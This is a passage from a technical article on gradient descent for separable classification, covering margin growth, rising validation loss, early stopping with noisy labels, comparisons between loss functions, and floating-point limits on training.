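For a homogeneous network, the quantity to plot is the norm raised to the power of the network's degree, and the loss falls faster than 1/t by a logarithmic factor. The comparison with a support vector machine makes sense only for the last layer. Soudry and colleagues point out that the linear theorem applies to that layer once the layer below it stops changing and its outputs are separable. If those outputs are still changing, the target ŵ changes too, so a small angle at one checkpoint is little evidence of convergence.

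### Why validation loss can rise while errors fall

Suppose the limiting classifier gets a validation example wrong, so that its margin under ŵ is -m for some m > 0. As the weights grow, the example's margin becomes about -m log t with an exponential tail and about -m√(2 log t) with the probit loss. Substituting these margins into the four losses gives the growth on this one example:

- exponential: t^m
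- logistic: m log t
- probit: z²/2 = m² log t, to leading order
- sigmoid: 1 - t^(-m), which stays below 1

The table gives exact values for m = 0.5, when the only training example is at (1, 0) and its weight starts at zero.

| Time t | Exponential | Logistic | Probit | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 31.6 | 3.48 | 3.55 | 0.969 |
| 10^6 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.65 | 0.999 |
| 10^9 | 31,623 | 10.36 | 7.60 | 0.99997 |

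The prediction on this example is the same in every row. Soudry and colleagues prove that, with the logistic loss, a single validation example that ŵ misclassifies makes the total validation loss grow at least like log t. Meanwhile the direction of w may still be improving and the number of errors falling, so they recommend using the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop.

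That advice suits a user who needs only the predicted labels. If the scores are also used as probabilities, the rising loss is a real problem, because the classifier is becoming more confident in its mistakes. Dividing every score by a constant chosen on validation data reduces this overconfidence without changing any prediction.

### Early experiments on images

The experiments published with the theory date from about 2017 to 2019 and used small image networks, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a constant step size. The norm in the table is the norm of the last layer.

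| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by 3.5 percentage points, so the run illustrates the effect clearly. It is weaker evidence that margin growth improves predictions, because most of the improvement came by epoch 400, when the network still made some training errors. After that, the validation error fell by only 0.2 points, or 20 images out of 10,000.

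The run also fits the limit theory only loosely. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 the training loss fell by a factor of about 67, whereas a 1/t law would give a factor of 10. The theorem for homogeneous networks applies only once the total loss is below log 2, or about 0.69. If the reported loss is an average over 50,000 images, the total was still about 1.5 at epoch 4,000.

Nacson and colleagues compared plain gradient descent with normalised gradient descent, which keeps its steps from shrinking, on the full training set. On MNIST's handwritten digits, a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units had a test error of 1.4% with normalised steps and 1.91% with plain ones after 3,000 iterations. On CIFAR-10, a 28-layer residual network had a test error of 6.93% with normalised steps and 9.90% with plain ones after 7,800 iterations.

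These results do not separate the effect of a larger margin from that of faster training. On MNIST, for example, the training loss stalled under plain gradient descent but kept falling with normalised steps. On CIFAR-10, stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay gave the lowest error, 4.45%, and removing both raised it to 7.75%. Weight decay keeps the weights from growing without limit, so the limit theory does not describe the most accurate run.

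Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and measured its normalised margin, which is the smallest margin divided by the product of the layers' norms. With a constant step size of 0.01, the normalised margin was still only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. It grew considerably faster when they made the step size inversely proportional to the training loss.

| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
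|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10^-10 | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10^-20 | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10^-120 | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10^-882 | 0.0012 | 99.1% |

The margin rose about 20-fold while test accuracy fell slightly. But robustness improved, meaning that an attacker had to alter an image more to change its predicted label. Most of that gain came by epoch 935, and on test images it appeared only for larger perturbations.

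### How much early alignment means

The angle to ŵ often drops quickly at first. Bao studies this phase for small steps on the exponential and logistic losses, using the cosine of the angle between w and ŵ to measure alignment. If no input is longer than 1, the proof guarantees a cosine of about γ, or about √γ when the average margin of the data is close to 1. Until the cosine reaches that level, it rises roughly like a constant plus a multiple of log log t.

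You can learn little about a particular run from this guarantee because its constants are enormous. If γ is 0.5, the average margin is 0.9 and the starting weights are perpendicular to ŵ, the explicit bound on the time to reach a cosine of 0.5 is more than exp(10^19). In Bao's simulation with γ = 0.5, reaching that cosine took 17 steps.

The simulations, which use 50 examples in the plane, the exponential loss and a step size of 1/1,024, also need careful interpretation. With γ = 0.1, the cosine passes √γ = 0.316 after 39 steps and 0.999 after 195. But 195 steps can move the weights by only about 0.2, so the average loss is still around 0.8 or higher and all the examples have similar weight in the gradient. The weights therefore point in nearly the same direction as the average input, which happens to lie near ŵ in this dataset.

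The average input can also have a moderate cosine with the maximum-margin direction and still be a bad classifier. In the dataset with ten copies of (1, 0.1) and one example at (-3, 1), the first step from zero has a cosine of 0.48 with the maximum-margin direction. When the inputs are rescaled to length at most 1, √γ is 0.32, so the cosine already exceeds Bao's threshold, but the classifier after this step gets the example at (-3, 1) wrong.

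### When stopping early is better

With noisy labels, the maximum-margin limit may not be worth reaching. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs whose labels follow a logistic model with true weights w*. There are at least as many features as examples, so the training data are separable even though the labels are partly random.

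They prove that a well-chosen stopping time brings the expected logistic loss as close as desired to its minimum as the sample grows. The estimated probabilities then approach the true ones. Their argument uses an inequality for any convex, smooth training loss. If training starts at zero with a small enough step size, then for every weight vector u,

‖w(t) - u‖²/(2ηt) + L(w(t)) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt)

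Suppose training stops at the first step t where L(w(t)) is at most L(u). At step t-1 the loss was still above L(u), so the inequality gives ‖w(t-1) - u‖ ≤ ‖u‖, which means w(t-1) was at most twice as long as u. If u is the true weight vector w*, or its most important components, the stopped classifier fits the data about as well as w* does, and its weight vector is not much longer than w*.

If training never stops, the scores go to plus or minus infinity. The estimated probabilities then go to 0 or 1 while the true ones stay in between, and the expected logistic loss becomes infinite. The expected probit loss does too. The expected sigmoid loss stays bounded, but the scores it produces are not probability estimates.

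Wu and colleagues show that the classifier's direction can also be poor, which rescaling the scores cannot fix. When only a few features matter and the total number of features is of order n log n for n examples, every classifier that makes no training errors has an excess error of at least order 1/√(log n). Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to 10^12. By contrast, early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to reach a given accuracy under mild conditions. The lower bound does not depend on the loss, so it still applies if the logistic loss is replaced with another that also fits every training label.

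In the simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the test loss and test error fell at first, then rose as training approached a perfect fit. In the CIFAR-10 run, the validation error kept falling. Label noise is a likely reason for the difference, since the simulated labels are partly random and most CIFAR-10 labels are correct.

The stopping time in the theorem depends on w*, which is unknown in practice, so it has to be chosen with a validation set instead. A run that stops early can usefully be compared with the minimiser of L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2ηt). Wu and colleagues prove that the angle between this minimiser and w(t) is at most 45° and that their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. This holds for any convex, smooth loss, including the logistic and probit losses. These bounds are loose, but unlike the limit theorems they hold at every step.

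### When the choice of loss makes little difference

With enough features, very different losses share the same limit. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) shows that every training example then tends to be a support vector. All the margins under ŵ equal 1, so ŵ is also the shortest vector that fits the labels exactly, which is the solution gradient descent on the squared loss finds when it starts at zero. For n examples with independent standard normal features, every example is a support vector with probability at least 1 - 2/n if the number of features exceeds 10n log n + n - 1. With 1,000 examples that is about 70,000 features, though in the paper's experiments the effect appeared well before its general conditions held.

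Let X be the matrix with one input per row and y the vector of labels. A direct test is to solve the linear system XXᵀa = y for a. If every entry of a has the same sign as the corresponding label, then Xᵀa satisfies the conditions for the support vector machine solution, and the angle can be measured from this vector. Training with the squared loss also converges to this direction exponentially fast, whereas training with the logistic or probit loss approaches it at logarithmic rates.

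Muthukumar and colleagues also show that fitting noisy labels is not always harmful. In one of their models, a few features have much larger variance than the rest, and one of those few determines the true label. With suitable variances and more than n² features, the excess error of the maximum-margin classifier tends to zero even when labels are noisy. How well the limiting classifier predicts therefore depends strongly on the data.

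Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy in Classification*, compared squared loss with cross-entropy on 28 language, speech and vision tasks, averaging five runs for each. Squared loss did as well or better on 22 of them. Most differences were small, and the larger ones did not all favor the same loss. Squared loss reached 73.2% accuracy on a paraphrase task, against 69.4% for cross-entropy, but 74.6% against 77.0% for one ImageNet network.

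The comparison favoured cross-entropy in one respect, since most of the settings came from papers that had tuned them for it, but Hui and Belkin did adjust the learning rate for the squared loss and rescale that loss when there were 42 or more classes. The 28 tasks are not all independent, because some of them count two error measures for the same speech model separately.

The squared loss has no vanishing right tail, so if the tail mattered much in ordinary training, a consistent gap between squared loss and cross-entropy would be likely. But the cross-entropy runs stopped once validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs, so the study does not test the long-time limit. It also omits the probit and sigmoid losses.

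### Numerical limits

The limits of computer arithmetic can stop a training run from progressing before the limit theory applies. The table gives the margins at which problems begin in 32-bit arithmetic. The second row assumes η = 1 and a single training example at x = 1.

| Event | Exponential | Logistic | Sigmoid | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct evaluation of the loss formula returns zero | 104 | 16.6 | 88.7 | 5.4 |
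| The update is too small to change the weight | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 5.4 |
| The slope falls below the normal range, 1.2 × 10^-38 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 13.1 |
| The slope rounds to zero | 104 | 104 | 104 | 14.4 |

The slope of the probit loss underflows at a much smaller margin than the slopes of the other losses, because it underflows when z²/2 reaches about 103, while the others underflow when z itself reaches 104. The difference nearly disappears when measured in training steps. With a fixed step size, the slope after t steps is about 1/t for the exponential loss and 1/(tz) for the probit loss, so both would need more than 10^43 steps to underflow.

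Rounding stops training much sooner. Adding less than about 4.8 × 10^-7 to a 32-bit number between 8 and 16 does not change it. In the one-example case, the logistic run therefore stalls at a weight of 14.6, after about two million steps. The probit run stalls at 5.4, after about 700,000 steps. With weights stored in the 16-bit bfloat16 format, the logistic run would stall at about 4.2, in fewer than 100 steps. Storing the weights in 64-bit precision postpones the stall.

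A training loss of exactly zero may also come from rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + exp(-z) rounds to 1 when z exceeds 16.6, so the computed logistic loss is zero although the true loss is not. A function that computes log(1 + x) accurately for small x avoids this. For the probit loss, the equivalent is a library function that computes log Φ(z) from the small upper tail 1 - Φ(z) when z is large.

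Underflow becomes a practical problem when the step size grows as the loss falls. Lyu and Li reached losses of 10^-882, which are too small even for 64-bit numbers. They therefore stored the logarithm of the previous epoch's loss and took gradient steps on the current loss divided by that earlier loss. When all margins in a batch exceeded 30, they replaced log(1 + x) with x and combined the exponents before evaluating any exponential, which kept every number within range.
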